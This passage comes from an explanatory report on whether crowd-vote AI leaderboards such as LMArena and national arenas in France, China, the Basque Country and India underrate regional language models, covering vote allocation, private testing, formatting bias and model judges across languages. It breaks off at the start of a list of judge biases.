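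Most languages will never get close to that. If a language supplied one in every thousand of Arena's votes in November 2026, it would have about 9,200 votes for 427 models. Each vote compares two models, so each model would have about 43 battles, and the margin of error on its score would be about 100 points. Even if speakers of that language preferred a local model to an average one 64% of the time, the ranking might not show it.

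## Which models are entered and how often they are compared

A local model can collect votes in its own language only if Arena chooses to enter it in battles. Under the current rules, Arena can list a model if its developer publishes the weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run the model), sells access through an API (which lets other software send prompts to the model) or offers it to the public in an app. Developers can also launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before they release it elsewhere. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a place. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) describes the company picking the best new models, guided by what its users wanted to try.

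Arena tightened its conditions in 2026. In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required only that a model be publicly available. By late October, Arena required APIs and apps to be open to a "global" public and accepted only "first-party foundation models". A company that sells its model only at home can no longer qualify through its API, although it could still publish the weights. The "first-party" condition seems to exclude a model that one team makes by further training another company's model. In early 2025, Arena still included one such model, Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama. Many regional teams build models this way because it costs far less than starting from scratch, and both SEA-LION (Southeast Asia) and PLLuM (Poland) include such models.

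The policy sets no entry fee and does not specify who pays for the computing. It requires developers to keep a new model's API running for 30 days after launch. LMArena began selling evaluations to developers in September 2025, and by June 2026 Arena reported an annualized run rate of $100 million. The published method does not give paying customers higher scores, but they can buy feedback from Arena's users that a university team may not be able to afford.

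### How Arena allocates battles

If 50 models were active and Arena treated them equally, each would appear in 4% of battles, because each battle has two models. Arena has never promised strict equality. In spring 2025 it showed the best and newest models more often, because users wanted to try them and new models needed votes quickly. Later that year, it began choosing models more often if their scores were higher or more uncertain. By April 2026 selection was "typically uniform", with exceptions for new and leading models. The latest wording still allows exceptions but no longer names those two groups. Each battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

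Arena's reweighting of votes, described earlier, is meant to stop these choices from biasing the scores, but it cannot supply missing votes. When selection depended on the score, a model that the mostly English-writing crowd ranked low would have been shown to fewer voters, including speakers of its own language. The published rules also do not match models to the language of the prompt, so a regional model is shown to speakers of its own language no more often than other models are.

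The most detailed study of these practices is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team work at Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's multilingual model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in few battles. They combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 public models from 42 developers. Because public records leave out anonymous test models, they also ran a script that entered 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. Arena discards votes from conversations that ask this, and the script voted only for ties. Models can misreport their origins, and the team could not attribute 14 of the anonymous ones.

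The table gives the number of anonymous models found on the text and image-understanding leaderboards, and the largest share of one day's battles that any single model from each developer took part in.

| Developer | Anonymous models found | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 34% |
| xAI | 1 | 22% |
| Meta | 43 | 18% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 16% |
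| Alibaba | 1 | 15% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 13% |
| Mistral | 0 | 11% |
| Tencent | 0 | 10% |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 0 | 7% |
| StepFun | 1 | 6% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 0 | 3% |

The larger version of Aya Expanse never exceeded 4%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often regardless of who makes them, and that large companies often have several of the best. Both sides therefore agree that exposure was unequal but disagree about whether that was fair.

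The highest daily share exaggerates the gap, because a developer with 25 models has many more chances of an unusually busy day than a developer with one. OpenAI's 34% is for GPT-4.5 and comes from 100 battles on 28 February 2025, the day after the date in its name, when Arena would have been collecting the model's first votes. Zhipu's 7% is 11 battles out of 148, so the true share could easily have been 4% or 11%. The pattern does not look like a penalty for being Chinese, since Alibaba and DeepSeek were close to Anthropic and an American non-profit had the lowest figure.

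### Private testing before release

A developer usually finishes training with several versions of a model. Private testing lets it enter them under code names such as "goblin" or "jerky", see which one voters prefer, and release that one. Arena shares the results only with the developer, which can withdraw a version at any time. By spring 2025 Arena had run more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models. Meta had 27 anonymous models on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no anonymous models from academic labs.

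Part of the benefit of entering many versions of a model is luck. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If a developer entered 50 identical copies of a model, the best score among them would on average be about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points from an approximation that overestimates it, and Arena estimates about 11, so the two sides nearly agree on the size of this effect. The error shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model enters the ranking with 3,000 votes and an 11-point bonus, another 3,000 votes would cut the bonus to about 5.5 points.

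The rest of the benefit comes from real differences between versions. If the versions' true strengths vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring of 50 would score about 47 points above the average version, and about 43 of those points would remain however many more votes were collected. The size of the gain depends on the assumed spread, which Arena called arbitrary. That criticism is fair, because Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

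Private testing can widen the gap in Arena scores between two equally capable developers when only one is trying to please Arena's users. A developer that tests 50 versions on Arena ends up with the one that suits Arena's technically minded users. A Korean company that chose between versions by asking Korean customers would miss the points gained this way, even if it had picked the better model for its purpose. Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is right by the standard of Arena's own voters, but other users may prefer a different version.

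Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model that can interpret images. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would gain about 6 points on average from noise of that size. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap slightly wider than their combined margin of error.

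In the best-known case, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry in April 2025 was an experimental version that was customized to appeal to voters and not available to the public. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version. A developer that launches early on Arena must now confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release.

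Arena denies that private testing was a secret privilege. It cites the rules published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, and says any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the old rules were unclear. The current policy does state this. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

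Arena has not adopted the researchers' two main proposals, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions tested at once, for example at three. Teams that publish their weights as soon as a model is ready remain at a disadvantage, because Arena then no longer counts the model as unreleased and will not stop a public test or withhold its result.

### What developers learn from the battles

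Developers also receive prompts. A company that serves its model to Arena through its own API sees everything that users send to it. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a developer whose model was hosted by another company could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7% and 41 models with more permissive licences 8.9%.

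Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only the models with the most permissive licences. Adding the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number, so the dispute is mostly about definitions.

The prompts are useful partly because they repeat. About 7% of those Cohere received in December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January. The prompts also show how the mix of languages changes. Singh and colleagues found that the Chinese share jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena launched a Chinese ranking, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025, though the later figure comes only from battles that included a Cohere model.

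To estimate how much training on Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained the same small Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Arena, and had GPT-4o choose the better answer to each prompt.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
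|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a 112% gain. If voters had the same preferences as GPT-4o, the change would equal about 200 Arena points. General knowledge did not improve.

Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model judge and no human votes, so the result is not reliable evidence about Arena scores. Singh and colleagues counter that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. However, that figure comes from comparing different models, and training a model on Arena-style prompts could help it more with one judge than with a varied crowd. The experiment also began with a lightly trained model, which had more room to improve than a leading company's would. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data teaches a model to answer Arena-style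 prompts, but weak evidence about how many leaderboard places a developer would gain.

The test has another limit for regional developers because every prompt was in English. A Polish team with little Arena data has less chance to train on questions that its own users may rarely ask. This would lower its score without making its model any worse for Poles. The disadvantage is only partial, since by spring 2025 Arena had released 1.5 million prompts that anyone could use.

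### Retired models

Arena also decides when a model stops collecting votes. In spring 2025 its code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. These included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

A retired model's score reflects the prompts users sent while it was on the leaderboard. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks halfway through and withdrew one model just before the change. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed. A model that was good at many languages but left Arena in 2023 would have missed most of the growth in non-English prompts, so its score would be lower than the one today's users would give it.

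Arena's criteria also put regional models at risk, because Arena may retire a model if several companies offer cheaper models with better overall scores. The comparison uses the global ranking, so a Hindi model could be retired even if Hindi speakers preferred it to every cheaper rival.

### Which non-Western models have a score

Arena covers the large Chinese developers well. Since July 2025, it has recorded new text models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and several smaller companies. Some of them use Arena before a final release. Baidu, for example, put three previews of ERNIE 5.0 on the text leaderboard in November and December 2025, with public scores, unlike Meta's 27 anonymous models.

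There is less evidence of anonymous testing by Chinese companies. Singh and colleagues found one such model each from Alibaba and StepFun, and none that they could attribute to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or ByteDance, though some of the 14 unidentified models may have been Chinese. If these figures were accurate, the early 2025 ranking probably rated Chinese models slightly lower than it would have if every developer had tested equally often. The figures are nearly two years old, so it is unclear whether this is still true.

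Models built for smaller markets are much rarer. Six prominent examples are Sarvam (India), SEA-LION, ALLaM (Saudi Arabia), HyperCLOVA (South Korea), PLLuM and Apertus (Switzerland). None of them appears among the additions in Arena's changelog from July 2025 to late October 2026, or in the November and early December entries in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Singh and colleagues did not come across them in early 2025 either. Probably none of the six has ever had a score, although the changelog covers only "notable" updates and an early version could have had one in 2023 or 2024.

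Other models from outside the United States and China have been entered. Falcon-180B, from the United Arab Emirates, was on the leaderboard by April 2025. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 joined the text leaderboard in August 2026. According to Financial News (2026), it was also the first Korean model on Arena's separate leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

Eligibility does not fully explain the absences. Sarvam's 105B model, Apertus, SEA-LION and PLLuM all have open weights, though the "first-party" rule may now exclude some versions of SEA-LION and PLLuM. Perhaps the developers never asked, or Arena expected little interest from its users. A publicly funded Polish project also has little to gain from a ranking in which few of the prompts are in Polish. These are guesses, since neither Arena nor the developers have published their reasons.

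A leaderboard neither understates nor overstates a model it has not scored. A model's absence is not reliable evidence that it is weak, though readers may take it that way, especially when the leaderboard lists hundreds of others. For example, Sarvam reports that its 105B model scored 71.0 on a newer version of ArenaHard, against 68.1 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which Arena listed in August 2025.

The regional models that appear on a leaderboard are probably stronger than regional models in general, because developers who expect a good result have more reason to enter. A Hindi ranking without Sarvam also can't show whether Hindi speakers would prefer Sarvam to the listed models.

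## Arenas run for one country or language

Several governments and universities have built their own arenas, partly to collect the votes that Arena does not. They choose which models to enter and recruit voters who speak the language, so their results are the most direct check on whether Arena underrates regional models. If it does, a regional model should rank higher with its home public than on Arena. A French model did, though formatting may explain much of that result. The results from China and the Basque Country are less clear.

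### compar:IA in France

The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024 to collect French prompts and preferences for training language models, which had little French to learn from. French made up 0.16% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2, according to the paper *compar:IA*. By 7 February 2026, more than 300,000 people had visited the site. They had typed over 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and given more than 250,000 votes and reactions.

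Visitors need no account and earn nothing for voting. They can vote on a whole conversation or react to single answers, and both count towards the ranking. After the vote, the site estimates how much electricity the two models used. The operators choose models for their popularity, diversity and relevance, and deliberately include open ones. Only 29 of the 104 models available in February 2026 were proprietary. As a result, some European models missing from Arena's recent additions have a score here. In June 2026, Switzerland's Apertus ranked 80th of 112 models and EuroLLM, from a European research project, ranked 69th.

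The operators know little about their voters, because they do not ask for age, job or location. Schools and universities use the site widely. Pix, a national platform that certifies digital skills, has added the site to its AI course, which the operators expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. About 18% of prompts concern science and technology, and 14% concern education. The operators suspect that people avoid asking about their work, since the site may publish any prompt.

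The first ranking appeared in November 2025 and was based on about 180,000 votes. Mistral Medium 3.1 came first, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max and DeepSeek v3. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was seventh, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was outside the top ten.

The French AI school aivancity criticized the result in *Popularity, Bias, and Sovereignty*, arguing that voters reward fluent writing over accuracy and that models trained on French text have a clear advantage. The school offers no data for the second claim, and it promotes its own ranking as more rigorous. The first claim is fair, but compar:IA's operators make it too, writing on the ranking page, *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026), that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and not factual accuracy. Elsewhere they call the positions "indicative rather than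 definitive". They also warn that their publicity may encourage more questions about French language and culture than French speakers normally ask a chatbot.

By 16 June 2026, Mistral Medium 3.1 had slipped to second, seven points behind a newer proprietary model, and Mistral Large 3 was third. Anthropic's best model was sixth, Alibaba's seventh and OpenAI's 18th. The gaps at the top are small, and Mistral Medium could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to ninth. Its 16-point lead over Anthropic's best model implies that voters would prefer it about 52% of the time, and its 43-point lead over OpenAI's best implies about 56%.

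### FlagEval-Arena in China

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, launched FlagEval-Arena in late September 2024. It advertised on WeChat and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) to reach people outside the AI field, and gave newcomers ready-made prompts. By early 2025 the arena had collected tens of thousands of valid votes.

Zheng and colleagues sorted about 2,000 of these voters' text prompts by hand and found that 68% sought information or an explanation, 13% asked for writing, 8% involved programming and less than 2% were about mathematics. On Arena, the shares of programming and mathematics prompts were at least three times as large.

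The voting buttons on FlagEval-Arena also differ, letting voters choose "better" or "much better" for either answer, as well as a tie or "both bad". Ties and "both bad" votes together made up 15% of votes, compared with 36% in an early sample from Arena. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the buttons, which let voters express a slight preference. A "better" vote counts as three quarters of a win and a "much better" vote as a full win, so a gap of 50 points on FlagEval-Arena doesn't mean quite the same as 50 points on Arena. The order of the models hardly changed when the researchers ignored the strength of preference.

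The table shows the top ten text models in March 2025. Models share a rank when their margins of error overlap too much to separate them.

| Model | Developer | Score | Rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 1149 | 1 | 3 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 1135 | 1 | 2 |
| Nanbeige2-Turbo | Nanbeige | 1132 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 1125 | 1 | 1 |
| Yi-Lightning | 01.AI | 1113 | 2 | 3 |
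| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 1095 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunyuan-Turbo | Tencent | 1091 | 3 | 1 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 1075 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1070 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 1045 | 4 | 4 |

The results do not clearly favor Chinese models. Six of the ten models are Chinese, but an American model has the highest score, and the next three, all Chinese, are statistically tied with it. Once the scores are corrected for length and formatting, models from Zhipu and Tencent share first place, and all ten models fall into four ranks. Zheng and colleagues think the scores are close because the strongest models all answer everyday questions well, so voters see little difference between them.

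The top ten is also an incomplete guide to how American models do with the Chinese public. FlagEval-Arena mainly includes models from Chinese companies, and its ranking left out some very recent models that had too few votes. It did include Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, which ranked among the best in English at the time, but none reached the top ten. They were also weak in Arena's own Chinese ranking.

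o1-mini did surprisingly well. When the team first added reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, users strongly preferred models that replied quickly. The team then built a separate mode for patient users with harder questions. If o1-mini collected many of its votes there, an unusual part of the crowd judged it, but Zheng and colleagues don't break down the votes by mode.

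### A two-week arena for Basque

Basque has roughly a thousandth as much text on the web as English, so a model may not know the language well. To find the best way to teach it to an existing model, researchers at the University of the Basque Country adapted a small Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside a model), in 17 different ways. They also adapted a larger version with 70 billion. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) compares these models with the original small Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

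About 1,680 people took part over 14 days and gave 12,890 preferences, or nearly eight each. They had to state their education and level of Basque, and most votes came from people with a degree and high or native proficiency. The researchers offered prizes for activity, which attracted some people who voted carelessly to win them, and banned those they caught.

Unlike Arena, the Basque arena had participants judge each pair of answers separately on content and language quality. If the two judgments conflicted, participants also chose which answer was better overall.

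| Model | Overall | Content | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1188 | 1183 | 1093 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1153 | 1150 | 1082 |
| Basque-adapted Llama, 70 billion | 1141 | 1127 | 1083 |
| Basque-adapted Llama, 8 billion | 1050 | 1047 | 1038 |
| Original Llama, 8 billion | 722 | 766 | 783 |

GPT-4o led the best Basque model by 47 points overall, which implies that voters would prefer it about 57% of the time. The Basque model was statistically level with Claude overall, and all three were level on language, but it trailed GPT-4o by 56 points on content. Sainz and colleagues suggest this was because the Llama model they started from was weaker. A single overall vote, as on Arena, would have shown that the Basque model lost, but not that its Basque was as good as GPT-4o's.

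### Indic LLM-Arena

India has many languages, and people there often mix them. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, designed its arena to allow for this. *Indic LLM-Arena* (Khan, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that mixes Hindi and English to ask about a new restaurant. Users can also speak their prompts or type Indian languages in Latin letters. Arena's language rankings assign one language to each prompt, so they don't handle mixed-language questions well.

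Khan also wants the votes to reflect local knowledge. If a user asks for a good housewarming gift, a model might suggest a bottle of wine, which would suit many Western homes. In many Indian homes, sweets or a figure of the god Ganesha would be a better gift. Voting and scoring otherwise work much as they do on Arena.

The arena opened in November 2025 without a ranking. AI4Bharat planned to publish one when it had enough votes, and later to add rankings by language, subject and task. A model needs about 1,160 battles for a margin of error of 20 points. Ranking 20 models with that margin would take 11,600 votes for one language and about 255,000 for all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, roughly as many as compar:IA collected in its first 16 months.

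Google Cloud supported the launch, and Google's models compete with those of Indian developers. AI4Bharat has promised to release its anonymised data and its code, which would let outsiders check the results. The French operators already release theirs, and anyone can recalculate their ranking from the votes.

### Why a home model might win

Of the three arenas with results, only the French one has a domestic model clearly in the lead. The explanation most favorable to Mistral is that its models write better French than their rivals.

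The Basque experiment is strong evidence that language skill can affect arena scores, because it changed the training and kept the underlying model the same. Adding Basque text raised a model's score by over 300 points when its training included no other Basque, and a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of battles. But the effect disappears once a model is fluent, as the three-way tie on language quality shows. French has far more text online than Basque, so the leading models probably all write it well enough that grammar decides few votes.

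The lower half of the French ranking also suggests that training a model for French is not enough to do well. Chocolatine, a model that an independent developer adapted for French, appears twice, at 109th and 111th of 112. These ranks may be partly unfair, because the operators found that the model needed special standing instructions to perform well, and some of its votes may date from before it had them. Mistral had 12 models in the June 2026 ranking, from second place to 108th. Its old models rank low, as old models from other companies do.

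#### A different crowd

The technical users who vote in French on Arena and the general French public who vote on compar:IA seem to have had fairly similar tastes. In December 2025, a month after Mistral Medium came first on compar:IA, Mistral's best model was fifth in Arena's French ranking without style control. Arena's default French ranking, which includes style control, places Mistral lower than compar:IA does, but most of the difference comes from that adjustment.

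The Chinese evidence supports the same conclusion. Claude 3.5 did poorly both with people recruited on WeChat and with Arena's Chinese-language voters, although the two groups probably differ. It came second in the Basque arena, so a general weakness outside English would not explain its poor results in Chinese.

Both French crowds may still differ from the French public. The operators of compar:IA believe their users are disproportionately people already interested in AI, and that promotion through schools and institutions adds to the imbalance. They cannot reweight the votes because they don't know who cast them.

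#### Easier prompts

When the first French ranking came out, someone posted it on the technology forum Hacker News. In a copy of the post on frontpage, the poster said Mistral Medium did well because most of the questions were not about code and compar:IA did not control for style.

The first point is plausible because everyday questions separate models less than programming does. Some results in the June 2026 ranking are hard to explain otherwise. A model with 4 billion parameters, released in March 2025, scored 1030, while a large proprietary OpenAI model from August 2025 scored 992. An open model with 27 billion parameters, also from March 2025, scored 15 points higher than a large Anthropic model released six months later. The larger models would almost certainly win on difficult programming or mathematics.

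Easy prompts shrink the advantage of the strongest models, so a pleasant manner counts for more. This would help small American and Chinese models as well as small French ones, so it does not favour home models as such. Whether the result is unfair to large models depends on what the reader needs a model for. A school that wants a chatbot for homework help has good reason to care about everyday questions, but a software company has little.

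#### Formatting

The Hacker News poster's second point has better evidence. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner, from data compar:IA released in July 2026. Zilinskas works for compar:IA, and the other two are at Université Paris Dauphine. For each vote, they rebuilt the text the voter could see at that moment and counted its bold phrases, headers, lists, emoji and code blocks. They then applied a correction much like Arena's style control.

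Bold text had the strongest link to winning. If one answer used more bold than the other by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference), its odds of winning were 19% higher, equivalent to about 30 points. The estimate accounts for which model wrote each answer, so it does not simply reflect good models using more bold. The table shows how correcting for formatting moved some models.

| Model | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
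|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2 | 15 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small (March 2026) | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 |

All three of Mistral's leading models fell by 13 places or more. Some OpenAI models rose and others fell, depending on how heavily they format their answers. In a fuller version of the French analysis, which also corrects for length and vocabulary, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 dropped 29 places.

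The correction may remove something users value, since bold type can help a reader find the answer. When the researchers accounted for length and measures of language, the link between bold text and winning fell from about 20% to 11%, which suggests that much of it comes from other features that tend to accompany bold text. They also found that the corrected rankings do not clearly measure ability better than the raw ones, and they recommend publishing both side by side.

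The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in conversations of several turns, perhaps because people who keep talking to a model read more closely. But users decide whether to continue, so those who do may just be different from those who don't. Varied vocabulary also raised the odds of winning, by about 17% for a typical-sized difference, and this hardly changed in longer conversations. It could reflect a French dislike of repetition, but the study covers only French votes, so it cannot show whether English speakers would respond differently.

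The Chinese figures suggest that French voters are not unusual in preferring formatted answers. Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of correction on their own votes and compared the results with Arena's. Larger numbers mean a stronger link between the feature and winning.

| Feature | Arena | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.191 | 0.231 |
| Headers | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Lists | 0.010 | 0.077 |
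| Bold text | −0.001 | 0.170 |

Bold text made no difference on Arena after accounting for the other features, but on FlagEval-Arena it mattered nearly as much as length. If ordinary users in France and China both like bold text more than Arena's technical users do, Mistral's success may come more from appealing to a general audience than from a home advantage. The comparison is rough because the two sets of votes cover different models and periods. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that well-formatted answers on their platform tended to be more thorough, so voters may have been rewarding the content.

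#### Which rivals take part

A home model can rank higher when strong competitors are missing. The June 2026 ranking on compar:IA appears to include no models from xAI or Baidu, which both did well with Arena's French voters. Their absence could mean that Mistral's rivals hold a few fewer of the top places, but it cannot explain much of the gap, since removing Baidu from Arena's uncorrected ranking moves Mistral up from fifth by only a place or so.

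The Basque arena had only two commercial competitors, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers chose for their strong Basque. Third place there means that the adapted Llama came close to two good models, but doesn't show how it would have done against others, such as Google's.

The operators' technical choices can also affect how models compare. Open models on compar:IA at first ran without the standing instructions that proprietary models usually have, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Some hosting companies may also serve compressed versions of open models without disclosing it. These problems would tend to hurt Mistral's open models, so they are unlikely to explain its lead.

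#### Recognising a model without its name

Patriotic voting is only possible if voters can tell which model is French. Blind voting hides the models' names but not their writing styles. In *Which AI is the most expert?*, the journalist Erkeletyan tried compar:IA with a question about banning AI on social and environmental grounds, and immediately ruled out ChatGPT because neither answer praised the question or used emoji. Erkeletyan correctly guessed that one answer came from a major company (the model was Google's Gemma 3 12B), but thought the other came from a small independent AI. That model was Zhipu's GLM 4.7, which has 357 billion parameters.

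One person's attempt is weak evidence, and a daily user of Mistral's chatbot might recognise its answers more easily. On compar:IA, users also picked the two models themselves in 19% of the votes with a clear winner, according to Zilinskas and colleagues. These voters only have to work out which answer came from which model, so a fan of Mistral could often recognise its answer by its style. Arena excludes such votes. Recalculating the French ranking with only the 72% of votes that come from random pairs would show how much this matters.

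An arena could measure recognition directly by asking voters to guess the maker of each answer before it reveals the names. If voters more often chose answers they attributed to Mistral, whether or not they were right, loyalty would be influencing their votes.

The French operators are extending compar:IA to Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania, where Mistral is a foreign company, which will also let them test home advantage. If Danish voters like Mistral's models as much as French voters do, neither patriotism nor a special command of French can be the main reason for the models' success in France. The test needs more data, since Danish speakers had typed only 1,240 prompts by February 2026 and the operators want tens of thousands in each language.

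## Checking vote rankings against model judges and fixed tests

Even a national arena can collect too few votes in a language to rank models, as with the 1,240 Danish prompts on compar:IA. Developers can instead have another AI model choose between answers, or set a test with known answers. Several regional models that Arena has never listed have results from one of these methods, which makes the results a good place to look for any strong ones that vote rankings miss. Most of these models do badly, although often against larger or newer rivals.

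### How a judge replaces the voter

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe an open-source toolkit in which a model judge gives each of two answers a score from 0 to 10. The software turns the difference into a probability:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score B − score A)))

Scores of 8 and 5 give the higher-scoring answer a 71% chance of winning, and scores of 10 and 9 give it 57%. These probabilities replace votes in the Bradley-Terry calculation.

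The toolkit can also estimate the Arena score of a model that has never been on Arena. The new model answers prompts from the battles that LMArena released, and the judge compares its answers with the recorded ones. To test how well a judge can replace voters, Lushtaku and colleagues had one re-judge 2,000 battles among 20 models. The resulting scores differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points. The top 50 models on Arena spanned only 50 points in May 2026, so these estimates can separate weak models from strong ones but cannot rank the leaders.

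On single battles, the judge and the voters agree only a little more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17 for the best judges in English. The researchers themselves reached only 0.2 when they re-judged 200 battles by hand, so the judges' score is less bad than it seems. Random disagreements average out over thousands of battles, but the effect of a judge's consistent preferences that voters don't share remains.

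A model judge's reliability in a given language can only be checked against human votes in that language. Lushtaku and colleagues required at least 100 battles per language, drawn from LMArena's data and compar:IA. They dropped three languages in which the judge's agreement with voters could have been due to chance, and the toolkit now supports 33. A judge would be most useful as a substitute for voters in languages that have almost none, but nobody can tell whether it is reliable there.

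### Apertus and EuroLLM under a judge

Lushtaku and colleagues tried the toolkit on eight small open models, including Switzerland's Apertus and two versions of EuroLLM. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. The multilingual test has 498 difficult prompts, machine-translated from English, and compares every model with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The English column comes from a similar test with different comparison models. The numbers are win rates, except in the last column. Model names include the number of parameters in billions.

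| Model | English | Arabic | Polish | Ukrainian | Chinese | Estimated Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50% | 42% | 41% | 42% | 57% | 1103 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 15% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 23% | 886 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 13% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 20% | 854 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 14% | 643 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global 3.35B | 2% | 5% | 3% | 4% | 12% | 600 |
| Apertus-8B | 2% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 13% | 586 |
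| EuroLLM-9B | 1% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 10% | 499 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 7% | 357 |

Alibaba's Qwen came first everywhere, and the European models came last or nearly last, even in Polish. French voters on compar:IA also put Apertus and EuroLLM in the bottom half in June 2026, though with EuroLLM ahead of Apertus. The judge's rankings and the French votes therefore roughly agree on how strong these models are.

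The European models do look better outside English, relative to some rivals. Olmo-3-7B, an American model of similar size, won 13% of its English comparisons while Apertus won 2%, but both won 3% in Ukrainian. The opponent may have been too strong for the Ukrainian test to tell them apart, since each model won on only about 15 of 498 prompts.

Lushtaku and colleagues also ran a "localized" version, in which they translated the judge's instructions into the four languages. No win rate moved by more than two percentage points. The prompts and answers stayed the same, so this shows that the language of the instructions hardly affects this judge's verdicts. A truly local test would use questions that a Polish user, for example, wants answered, but these prompts began as questions that Arena's users typed in English.

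EuroLLM can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, a handicap unrelated to language. The researchers had to shorten about 5% of its prompts, and about 9% of the larger version's answers ran into the length limit. Qwen also had the advantage of reasoning before it answered, but this probably explains little of its lead. The Olmo model that reasons first scored only 32 points above the one that does not, while Qwen scored 604 points above the EuroLLM model of the same size.

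### How far judges can be trusted across languages

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with human preferences in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Native or near-native speakers reviewed 2,205 pairs of answers, choosing a winner or a tie in each pair for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

The best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the human choices. Always giving the most common choice for each criterion would have matched 66.0%, mainly because annotators rated most pairs as ties on safety and truthfulness. On a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing wins for A, wins for B and ties, the judge scored 49.4, against 28.3 for the constant answer. Judges can tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, but they pick a winner far too often when people see no difference.

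The model judges were not consistently less reliable in smaller languages. They agreed with people most in Hindi, where annotators called ties on overall quality in only 2% of pairs, compared with 33.5% in Urdu, a closely related language. The judges were reluctant to call ties, which probably raised their agreement with people in Hindi and lowered it in Urdu. In Yoruba, three of the judges matched only 6% of the human choices on safety because they almost always picked a winner.

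Three biases matter for regional models:

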